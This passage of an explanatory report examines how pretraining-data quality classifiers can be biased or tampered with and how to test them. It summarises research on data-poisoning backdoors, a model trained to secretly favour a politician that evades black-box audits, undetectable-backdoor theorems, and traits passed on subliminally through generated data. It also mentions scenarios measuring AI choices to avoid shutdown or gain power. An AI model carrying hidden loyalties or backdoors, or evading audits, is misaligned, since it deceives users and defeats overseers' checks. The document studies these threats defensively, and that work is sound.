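To find out whether the fault began with the annotator, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a later version of the original annotator. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting and spread the sample evenly over Llama's possible scores. Most web pages score low, so the even spread gave extra weight to pages that Llama had rated highly, including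 any it had overrated.

The developer could check this more directly by having the annotator score both versions of each page. If the annotator also scored the Wikipedia-style version higher, the small classifier might have learned to do so from the annotator's labels, and the developer would have to change those labels. If the annotator scored both versions the same, the difference probably arose in the small classifier.

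### Does rewriting change only the style?

Qwen sometimes changed the content despite its instructions. When it rewrote a worksheet on binary code, it added a sentence recommending the worksheet to educators, though the score barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. In the tea review, the writer had steeped the tea three times, and Qwen added that this was all in a single day. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies and that their figures are approximate.

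A rewriting model may also correct spelling or adjust the tone while making the requested change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can distort a paired test. They added spelling errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then told a language model to change only whether each review began with a vowel. The model also corrected the errors. In one case, a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the first letter affected the score.

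The solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original first letter but keeps the corrected spelling, so comparing the two rewrites removes the effect of the corrections. The review scored −5.6 after both rewrites, and over the whole experiment the estimated effect of the first letter was close to zero.

To apply this to a quality classifier, a developer would have a model turn each page into a Wikipedia-style version, *W*, and then turn *W* back into an informal web page, *P*. The estimated effect of the style is the average of

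*s*(*W*) − *s*(*P*),

where *s* is the classifier's score. Suppose the original pages average 1.2, the Wikipedia-style versions 1.5 and the informal rewrites 1.4. A single rewrite suggests that style adds 0.3 points, but the double rewrite suggests that it adds only 0.1. The other 0.2 came from changes that both rewrites have in common, such as corrected spelling.

The method assumes that the unintended changes are similar in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the style. If the model adds explanations only when it writes like an encyclopedia, the estimate will still include the effect of those explanations. Someone should therefore read a sample of the pairs.

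Developers can avoid this problem by using texts that people have already written in several styles. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify the style of Bible translations, which word the same verses differently, and varied how much content the styles shared. Classifiers trained on styles with little shared content did worse when the researchers removed content clues, while those trained on styles with more shared content were more reliable.

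The experiment also suggests a way to make a quality classifier rely less on style. The developer could add both the plain and the Wikipedia-style version of a page to the training examples, with the same label. Style would then not help the classifier predict the label for those pages.

### Counting the decisions that flip

A filter's decision depends only on whether the score passes a threshold, so the developer should check how many decisions change from keep to discard, and how many change the other way, as well as the average score. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 pairs.

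| | Rewritten version rejected | Rewritten version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original rejected | 880 | 55 |
| Original accepted | 15 | 50 |

McNemar's test uses only the 70 pairs in which the decision changed. If the rewriting had no tendency to help or hurt, flips in each direction would be equally likely, and about 35 would go each way. With *b* flips to acceptance and *c* flips to rejection, the test statistic is

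χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (55 − 15)²/70 ≈ 22.9.

The square root of 22.9 gives a z-score of 4.8, and a result this extreme would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. If the developer had treated the acceptance rates of 6.5% and 10.5% as coming from unrelated pages, the z-score would have been 3.2. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the noise from differences between pages.

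The direction of the flips matters as well as their number. If 40 pages had flipped to acceptance and 30 to rejection, the total would still be 70, but χ² would be only 1.4. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time, so there would be little evidence that the classifier favoured either version, although it would still be sensitive to rewriting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report only flips from rejection to acceptance, so readers can't apply McNemar's test to their results. The higher average scores suggest that flips the other way were less common.

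With enough pairs, even a trivial bias becomes statistically significant. In 100,000 pairs, 550 flips one way and 450 the other would give a χ² of 10, although the share of accepted pages would change by only 0.1 percentage points. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

The pairs also need to be independent. If a developer makes 1,000 pairs by putting 50 names into 20 sentences, one unusual sentence could cause 50 flips. It is better to use many different pages, or to treat all the pairs from one sentence as a single group. A developer who runs several tests must also allow for false alarms. *Rejected Dialects* used Holm's method, which compares the smallest of 17 p-values with 0.05/17, the next with 0.05/16 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

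### A filter can help without measuring quality

A developer may accept a filter that measures something other than quality if it produces better models. Nait Saada and colleagues found that even a classifier trained on trusted examples can improve models without measuring quality. Developers commonly assume that such a classifier improves training by choosing web pages that resemble the trusted text. If so, models trained on stricter selections should become better at predicting that text.

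To test this, the team trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered with varying strictness, using several trusted collections. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But for every collection except the science questions, the models' loss on the trusted text fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

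The classifier's score depends on a ratio: a kind of page's share of the trusted collection divided by its share of the web. Suppose one kind makes up 6% of the trusted collection and 3% of the web, while another makes up 2% and 0.2%. The first is three times as common as the second in the trusted collection, but its ratio is only 2, compared with 10 for the second, so a strict filter would choose the second. The filter favours pages that are unusual on the web as well as typical of the trusted text, so it excludes much of the web's noise without reproducing the trusted collection.

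The team compared this with a method that tries to match the trusted collection directly. With OpenOrca as the trusted collection, the matching method produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but were less accurate on the science questions.

In another experiment, a classifier based on OpenOrca selected the top 20% of a web corpus. The team treated this selection as a new trusted collection, trained a second classifier on it and used that classifier to select the top 1% of the corpus. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the trusted collection. This supports the idea that filtered text can be better for training than the text it supposedly imitates. However, the trusted collection was itself filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that filtered text would be better than a large collection of carefully edited writing.

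Given these findings, a label such as "high quality" is misleading, because the score also depends on the negative examples. Two classifiers trained with the same positive examples may rank the same documents differently if one uses raw web pages as negative examples and the other uses cleaned pages. Developers should repeat the paired tests whenever the positive or negative examples change.

### Faults that nobody thought to test

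Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. A quality classifier might give a page the same score whether it names Emma or Kwame, but penalise pages that mention a disability. Or it might ignore names in arithmetic problems but not in biographies. Developers can widen a test suite by interviewing people whose writing the filter might exclude, as Röttger's team did with organisations that work on online hate.

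A test suite can also catch deliberate tampering if the developer has guessed what the tampering targets. For example, a classifier might have a hidden rule that gives low scores to pages about one company's safety record. A developer could check for this by taking a page about workplace accidents and inserting the names of 500 companies in turn. An unusually low score for one name would expose the rule, provided the list included that company and the page was close enough to the subject the rule targets.

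If the rule depends on an arbitrary phrase, a developer can't realistically find it by guessing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ different four-word sequences, and scoring them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years. A developer could therefore run thousands of pairs and find nothing wrong, even though an attacker who knows the phrase needs only one attempt.

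## Would average benchmark scores reveal a targeted fault?

A drop in average benchmark scores may reveal a filter fault that affects much of the corpus. In DCLM, changing only the positive examples for the classifier moved the average score by several points. Average scores are a much weaker check for tampering, because an attacker can limit the change to a phrase or subject that the developer may not guess.

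A tampered filter can remove good pages on one subject, so the model never learns it. Average benchmark scores don't reveal this loss because it affects too few questions. The filter can also admit harmful pages that an untampered one would have rejected, and the model then learns something it shouldn't. Average scores may not reveal that either, since the learned behaviour may not affect any of the benchmark questions.

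### How an average hides a lost subject

Suppose a benchmark has 14,000 questions, about as many as MMLU, and 30 of them concern a subject that a tampered filter has removed from the training data. A model trained on data from an untampered filter answers 18 of the 30 correctly (60%), while a model trained on data from the tampered filter answers 9 correctly (30%). Losing those nine correct answers lowers the average score by about 0.06 percentage points.

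In general, if a share *f* of the questions concerns the subject and accuracy on them falls by *d* points, the average falls by

Δ = *f* × *d*.

Here *f* is 0.21% and *d* is 30 points. If the developer averages this benchmark with seven others, the fall shrinks to 0.008 points.

Seed noise is far larger than this effect. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.24 points, nearly four times the effect. The developer would need about 175 runs on each dataset to reduce the standard error to half the effect.

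The average would reveal the loss if the subject made up more of the benchmark. Guessing on four-option questions still scores 25%, so *d* can't exceed 35 points in this example. For the average to fall by twice the standard error, the subject would need about 200 of the 14,000 questions (1.4%), and few narrow subjects have that many.

The size of *d* also depends on what the model would have learned without the tampering. A small model may learn almost nothing about one company's safety record even if the filter works properly, so *d* would be close to zero. The harm might appear only in the full-size model, and developers can seldom compare that model with another of the same size.

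Splitting the benchmark by subject helps only a little. A fall from 60% to 30% on 30 questions has a z-score of about 2.4. But 14,000 questions make 467 groups of 30, and about three would show a fall this large by chance.

### How many questions a dedicated test needs

A developer who suspects a particular subject can write a test for it. To compare two models, the number of questions needed is about

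*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

*p*₁ is the accuracy expected with an untampered filter, and *p*₂ is the accuracy after tampering. *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and *z*₂ sets the risk of missing a fault. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real drop in accuracy, they are 1.96 and 1.28.

| Accuracy falls from 60% to | Questions needed |
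|---|---|
| 30% | 53 |
| 40% | 127 |
| 50% | 515 |
| 55% | 2,049 |

So a test of 53 questions on the affected subject can detect a loss that would be hidden in a test of 14,000 general questions. The figures account for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for variation between random seeds.

Testing 1,000 subjects would take about 143,000 questions, because the Bonferroni correction raises the number needed to detect a fall from 60% to 30% to about 143 per subject. Sampling rejected pages by subject takes less work, since the developer only has to run the classifier on existing pages and doesn't have to write questions or train a model. Both methods work only if the developer's list includes the attacker's subject.

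### An experiment that removed text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a training corpus, then measured the resulting model's general abilities and behaviour. They wanted to know whether a model learns how to behave partly from what people write about AI. Their blocklist flagged text about AI and unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-human beings, such as evil computers in science fiction. They removed 9.30% of the pretraining data this way and replaced it by repeating some of the remaining text.

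The team compared two models of 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on this text and the other on the unfiltered text. It tested both models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The action that the team classed as misaligned would help an AI system do something like avoid shutdown or gain power. Some scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and others from textbooks. The team then gave both models the same further training as assistants.

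| Measure | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven ability benchmarks, after assistant training | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Misaligned choices, article scenarios, before assistant training | 45% | 31% |
| Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios, before assistant training | 40% | 22% |
| Misaligned choices, article scenarios, after assistant training | 35% | 31% |

Scores on MMLU and school mathematics problems did not change, and the average fell only slightly. About half of that fall came from one test of how well a model handles the individual letters in words. A developer looking at the average would not have guessed that nearly a tenth of the data was missing, or what the missing data was about.

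The untuned models' behaviour changed much more. The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices in the scenarios than the unfiltered model, but it scored higher on a questionnaire for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The team suggests that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers to the questionnaire were closer to random. That explanation doesn't fit the scenarios, where random answers would be misaligned half the time and the filtered model's rate was further from 50% than the unfiltered model's.

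Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, and their error estimates cover changes in the wording of the questions but not in the random seed. The difference in the ability average could easily be noise. The gaps of 14 and 18 points in the untuned models' choices are less likely to be noise, but repeated runs would show how stable they are.

### Why someone might want to remove a subject

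The people training the model in that experiment deliberately chose the blocklist. In *Position*, a paper on how censors could use techniques developed for AI safety, Ball and Hackemann (2026) explain why others might want similar control. They identify governments and the companies that train large models as best placed to misuse such techniques. A government might want to suppress dissent or an episode in its history, and a company might want to promote its owner's interests or politics.

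Filtering the training data appeals to a censor because, according to Ball and Hackemann, a model can't supply information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user provides it. A keyword list can remove mentions of a particular event, while a classifier can remove something more abstract, such as a political viewpoint. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter out politically problematic information and compile lists of forbidden keywords.

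Government censorship can affect models whose developers don't want to censor anything. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that language. Developers can't correct this with an unbiased filter, because a filter can't restore pages that nobody was allowed to publish.

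They consider pretraining filters the most demanding of the techniques they examine, because the censor needs access to the training pipeline and enough computing power to train a large model. That is true of a censor who trains the model, but someone who tampered with a classifier that other developers use would need much less, because those developers would run the filter and pay for the training.

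### What a few admitted documents can do

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If no benchmark question contains the trigger, the backdoor doesn't affect the average score, however badly the model behaves when the trigger is present.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to create such a backdoor. They pretrained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents mixed into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

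The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German gradually weakened as the team continued training on clean text.

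If someone planted 250 documents in a pool the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication, about one document in 39 million would be planted. A person reading random documents at one a minute would need nearly 1,000 working years for a 95% chance of seeing a planted one.

The team added the planted documents directly to the training text. A working quality filter would probably have rejected many of them because they contained long stretches of random tokens. That is one reason an attacker might also want to tamper with the filter.

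Text that a filter lets through can also change a model's behaviour without a trigger. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues continued training the unfiltered model on a billion tokens, half of them from generated documents about AI systems that take misaligned actions. These documents made up about 0.09% of all the model's training text. Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 73.5% on the article scenarios and from 40% to 68% on the textbook scenarios, which the team had not used to write the documents. After assistant training, the model still made misaligned choices 46% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Both models averaged 0.49 on the ability benchmarks.

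### What a filter with 99.9% detection would still admit

Filters can also look for planted documents. If a filter catches a share *r* of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant about

*N* = 250/(1 − *r*).

Banerjee and Aarne use this reasoning to argue that even a very accurate filter may not be enough. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of planted text. They calculate that an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, only 0.00029% of the corpus.

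The arithmetic is correct, but it uses 1,150 tokens per document, whereas Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680. At that average, the attacker would need 420 million tokens.

| Share of planted documents caught | Documents the attacker must plant | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00000042% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million | 0.000042% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.00042% |
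| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 4.2 billion | 0.0042% |

By the table's figures, an attacker who altered the 99.9% filter to pass the planted documents would need 250 documents instead of 250,000.

The calculation depends on a long extrapolation, since the hypothetical model is nearly 400 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues pretrained. It also assumes that each planted document has the same independent chance of getting through the filter. An attacker who can test documents against the filter would do better, but if the planted documents are similar, the filter may catch them all.

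A large attack would also leave evidence among the rejected documents. Suppose the 99.9% filter wrongly rejects 0.1% of clean text, or 100 billion tokens. If clean and planted documents have the same average length, about one rejected document in 240 would be planted. Someone who read 700 random rejections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the planted text was recognisable. An attacker who had tampered with the filter would avoid this risk, because the filter would accept the planted documents.

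### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves a limit on what a developer can learn by testing a borrowed classifier. The theorem assumes that the attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change an input so that the classifier assigns it whatever class the attacker wants.

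Consider any test *T* that finishes in a practical amount of time and either accepts a classifier or raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|P(*T* raises an alarm on the tampered classifier) − P(*T* raises an alarm on an honest one)|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the length of the key, *k*, grows.

One guarantee covers every classifier, but only against tests that submit inputs and observe outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. The guarantee against tests with full access covers only certain simple models built on randomly chosen features, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. Developers normally filter web text with other kinds of classifier.

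The theorem covers inputs that the attacker has altered, so it is relevant to a filter that admits planted pages. It doesn't show that an attacker can hide the removal of a whole subject. To remove other people's pages about a company's safety record, the filter must reject pages that don't carry the attacker's secret change. A developer who submits enough of those pages can see that they are rejected.

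The theorem also doesn't rule out checks on the real pool. A developer who tests the classifier in advance doesn't have the attacker's altered pages, but those pages must pass through the filter to do any harm. An independent classifier that scored the same pool might reject them, and someone could then read the pages on which the two classifiers disagreed.

### Checking the data instead of questioning the model

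Checking the training data can reveal tampering that is very hard to find in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them to help that politician, but were otherwise meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

The researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent, and at most 1% of conversations about another politician. On ordinary conversations, the models' predictions were almost identical to those of the original models, so a general benchmark would probably not have revealed the behaviour.

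Lamerton and Roger then tried five kinds of black-box test, in which an auditor can only submit text and read the output. In one, the auditor asked the model about its loyalties. In others, the auditor wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model continue. Even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would bring out the behaviour, none of the five tests detected the loyalty unless the auditor also knew which politician to ask about. For an auditor who knew the politician, the best result on the three main models was 17%. An automated auditing program also failed to reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals without detailed knowledge of the loyalty.

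Checking the data worked better. The researchers diluted the harmful conversations with ordinary ones, then had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale from 1 to 5 by how concerning each one was. The table shows how many of the conversations with the highest rating were harmful.

| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
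| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person who read these few conversations would have found an explicit harmful example in every mixture. But the counts are tiny and don't show what share of the harmful conversations the monitor caught. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13 harmful conversations, so the five the monitor rated highest were probably fewer than half of them.

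Pretraining data is much harder to monitor. Even the most diluted mixture had a harmful share about 20,000 times as high as the training data for Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models. The monitor also gave its highest rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample, or roughly 2% of them. At that rate, it would flag about 200 million clean documents in a pool of 9.7 billion. A developer could reduce the number of false alarms by running the monitor only on pages that one classifier accepts and another rejects.

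The attacker's aim also affects how much data the attack needs, and so how easy that data is to find. Lamerton and Roger found that a simple backdoor, with one trigger phrase and one fixed response, worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The secret loyalty needed about 60,000. For complicated behaviour, 250 documents may be far too few, although the two studies planted their examples at different stages of training. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could write subtler examples that a monitor would miss.

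### Real cases

The real cases these researchers discuss are related to filter tampering but not examples of it. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories from which the developers of DeepSeek R1 drew training data. The text gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions, but Pliny did not alter a filter. The Chinese companies that Ball and Hackemann discuss chose their own filters to comply with government policy.

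Neither case involved an outsider secretly altering another developer's filter. Banerjee and Aarne treat that as a threat to guard against, whether the outsider replaces the filter or corrupts the data developers use to build it. The concern is based on demonstrations of individual steps, such as taking over an abandoned model name or planting a backdoor with 250 documents. A lack of reported cases would be only weak reassurance, because a narrow change might not affect any score the developer monitors.

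### Which checks find which faults

The table compares the checks by how likely they are to find each kind of fault.

| Check | Honest error | Subtle bias | Targeted tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark scores | Good for widespread faults in tested abilities | Weak, and a benchmark with the same bias rewards it | Very weak |
| Tests on one subject | Good if the model would otherwise know the subject | Good for large losses | Good for a removed subject on the list, weak for an unknown trigger |
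| Reading random documents | Good for common faults | Weak, because single decisions look reasonable | Very weak |
| Sampling pages by subject | Good for the subjects sampled | Good with comparable subjects | Good for a removed subject on the list |
| Restoring groups of rejected text | Good for large losses | Fair | Fair if the removed pages form a recognisable group |
| Comparing independent classifiers | Good unless they share the error | Good unless they share the bias | Fair, if someone examines disagreements by subject |
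| Paired inputs | Good for the features tested | Good for the features tested | Weak unless someone guesses the target |
| Fixed versions and checksums | Only changes made after testing | Only changes made after testing | Good for a later replacement, none for a fault present from the start |
| Score records | Help to trace and repair a known fault | Allow comparisons between groups of pages | Help to find the affected pages once someone suspects a target |

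## Can generated text that passes inspection still carry a trait?

When a language model rewrites a web page, it chooses every word, and many versions would be equally faithful to the original. Its choices depend on its weights and instructions, so they may reflect traits that have nothing to do with the page. Suppose a neutral model writes "large" half the time and "big" otherwise, while a model with some hidden preference writes "large" 52% of the time. Nobody could notice this by reading a hundred pages. But over 10,000 such choices, the second model would write "large" about 200 more times than the first, which is four times the standard deviation of 50. A statistician with text from both models could detect this difference without being able to tell what it meant.

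Generated text that passes inspection may still carry a trait to a model that trains on it. In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student through generated data that has no visible connection with the trait. A reviewer might therefore correctly approve every document and still let the trait through. The trait could be an accident of the generator's own training or something that an attacker put there.

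### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025, and *Nature* later published their paper as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loved owls. They had it continue short lists of numbers and discarded answers that broke the required format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed 23–38% of the number data. Cloud, Le and colleagues then trained another copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

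*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a student model trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour owls chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. Traits also passed through computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems. In another experiment, a teacher trained to behave badly in general passed this on through numbers, even after researchers removed those with negative associations. Transfer was less reliable in Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, which acquired a preference for only some of the animals tested.

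### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about (as summarised in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. This change shifts the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

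δ = *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ.

The overlap between the two changes is then

δ · Δ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, and the score 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ measures its tendency to write the number 7. Raising *w*₁ also strengthens its preference for owls. Someone raises the teacher's *w*₁ by 0.1 to strengthen that preference, which also raises the score for 7 by 0.2. Training a student with the same starting weights to imitate the teacher's numbers, with a step size of 0.1, raises its *w*₁ by 0.04 and its *w*₂ by 0.02. The student's preference for owls grows, although it was trained only on numbers. In a model with different starting weights, raising *w*₁ might lower the score for 7. Training that model to write more 7s would then lower *w*₁ and weaken its preference for owls.

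The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, with no guarantee once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes a similar point about the student, whose later steps no longer start from the shared weights. Moving closer to the teacher overall also doesn't guarantee the student will acquire a particular trait. And because the theorem assumes a shared start, it neither predicts nor rules out transfer between different models.

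### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Developers rarely train models on long lists of numbers, but they do train them on rewritten prose. Gisler and colleagues tested whether such prose can carry a trait even when its meaning stays the same. They had a language model write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one on how microscopes magnify small objects. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. The researchers told it in the system prompt that it loved a certain animal, but asked it to paraphrase the sentences faithfully.

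A judge model scored every paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded those at or below 0.95, along with any that contained words linked to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed. The team trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher with no animal prompt. It asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The table shows how many percentage points more often the first copy chose its teacher's animal than the second copy did.

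| Teacher's animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

For the last column, the teacher paraphrased attacks on dolphins, its favourite animal, including a claim that they are vicious bullies. The student still came to prefer dolphins. The team read the paraphrases that the second judge had flagged and found seven that softened or reversed a criticism of dolphins, about 0.3% of those accepted. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result either. A student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same attacks chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, up from 31.8% before training, a difference that could easily be chance.

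These results are strong evidence that text can be faithful to its source and still change a student model's preferences. It is much less clear how often this happens, because only two of the five animals showed a large effect and GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student throughout. The significance tests cover variation between questions, not between repeated training runs, and no human independently checked the paraphrases for faithfulness.

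### Can a judge's scores carry a trait?

An annotator that labels pages adds no words to the corpus, so its traits could pass to a student only through its choices. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student, which had no special prompt, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge calculated the probability of each continuation under a prompt telling it that it loved cats and again under a neutral prompt. The difference gave the score:

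Δ*s* = log *p*(continuation | cat prompt) − log *p*(continuation | neutral prompt).

The team labelled the highest-scoring continuation as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Training on these labels moved the student's preference towards cats, and training on reversed labels moved it away. The same happened with lions, but the effect was weaker for pandas.

Subtracting the neutral score isolates the judge's bias from everything else that affects its scores. An ordinary annotator gives one score that mixes any such bias with its judgement of the text, so Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained students on a judge's full score. A small model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers in groups of eight, and training made it more likely to write the lists that the judge had scored highest. They found clear evidence of transfer in 17 of 48 combinations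 of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals.

The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

Neither experiment tested a web filter, which selects documents that already exist. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a closer comparison, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues called logit-linear selection. It scores existing preference data by how well they agree with a teacher that has been given a trait, then selects data by that score. Training on the selected data can pass on the trait. A model can therefore transmit a trait by choosing text, at least when someone designs the score for that purpose. The risk from an annotator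 that scores educational value is probably much lower, because a small classifier would first have to learn the annotator's irrelevant preferences from those scores.

### The LoRA dispute

Most experiments with open models train the student using LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*₀, the corrected matrix is

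*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* is their rank and *α* sets the size of the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning changes 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 learns only 64,000.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect arises from this restriction. They repeated the number experiment at many different ranks, on Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Gemma 3. As the rank rose, transfer grew stronger and then weaker, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It vanished when they trained all the weights. Pretraining normally trains every weight, so this result would be reassuring if it held generally.

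They also found that transfer depended on the system prompt. A student trained under Qwen's default prompt at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. When it was tested with no system prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

However, the comparison between ranks used one learning rate, although the best rate for LoRA can vary with rank. It also used 10,000 examples per student, which may be too few for full fine-tuning. The training settings could therefore partly explain the missing effect.

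Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that, when added to them, makes the model behave as if it had a certain trait. To estimate the teacher's vector, the team averaged the teacher's activations over many inputs with the trait prompt, then subtracted the average with a neutral prompt. They argue that a student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the teacher's text.

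To test this, the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers but left the trait prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When the team removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own learned direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

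The theory also helps predict which traits transfer. Among 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, those whose vectors changed the model's preferences most tended to transfer best, with a correlation of 0.75. The theory also explains why traits are hard to transfer between models, since another model may represent the same animal with a different direction.

The two accounts agree on much of the mechanism. Nief and colleagues also found that, at low ranks, a single direction in the LoRA correction accounted for most of the effect. Blank and colleagues likewise saw no subliminal transfer with full fine-tuning, and they concluded that adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, were necessary too. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer with full fine-tuning and a non-adaptive optimizer in Pythia-160M, a model with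 only 160 million parameters. Their result shows that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is always necessary, though it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a large model.

### Transfer between different models

Some explanations require the teacher and student to share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for example, argues that only a student with the same internal structure can trace a pattern in the numbers back to the teacher's bias. Tang and colleagues tested this claim on Pythia models and on OLMo models from the *DataDecide* experiments, varying the starting weights, pretraining data order, corpus and architecture.

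The next table shows the share of students with a higher probability of naming the teacher's animal than every control, and the median gain among those students alone.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
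| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
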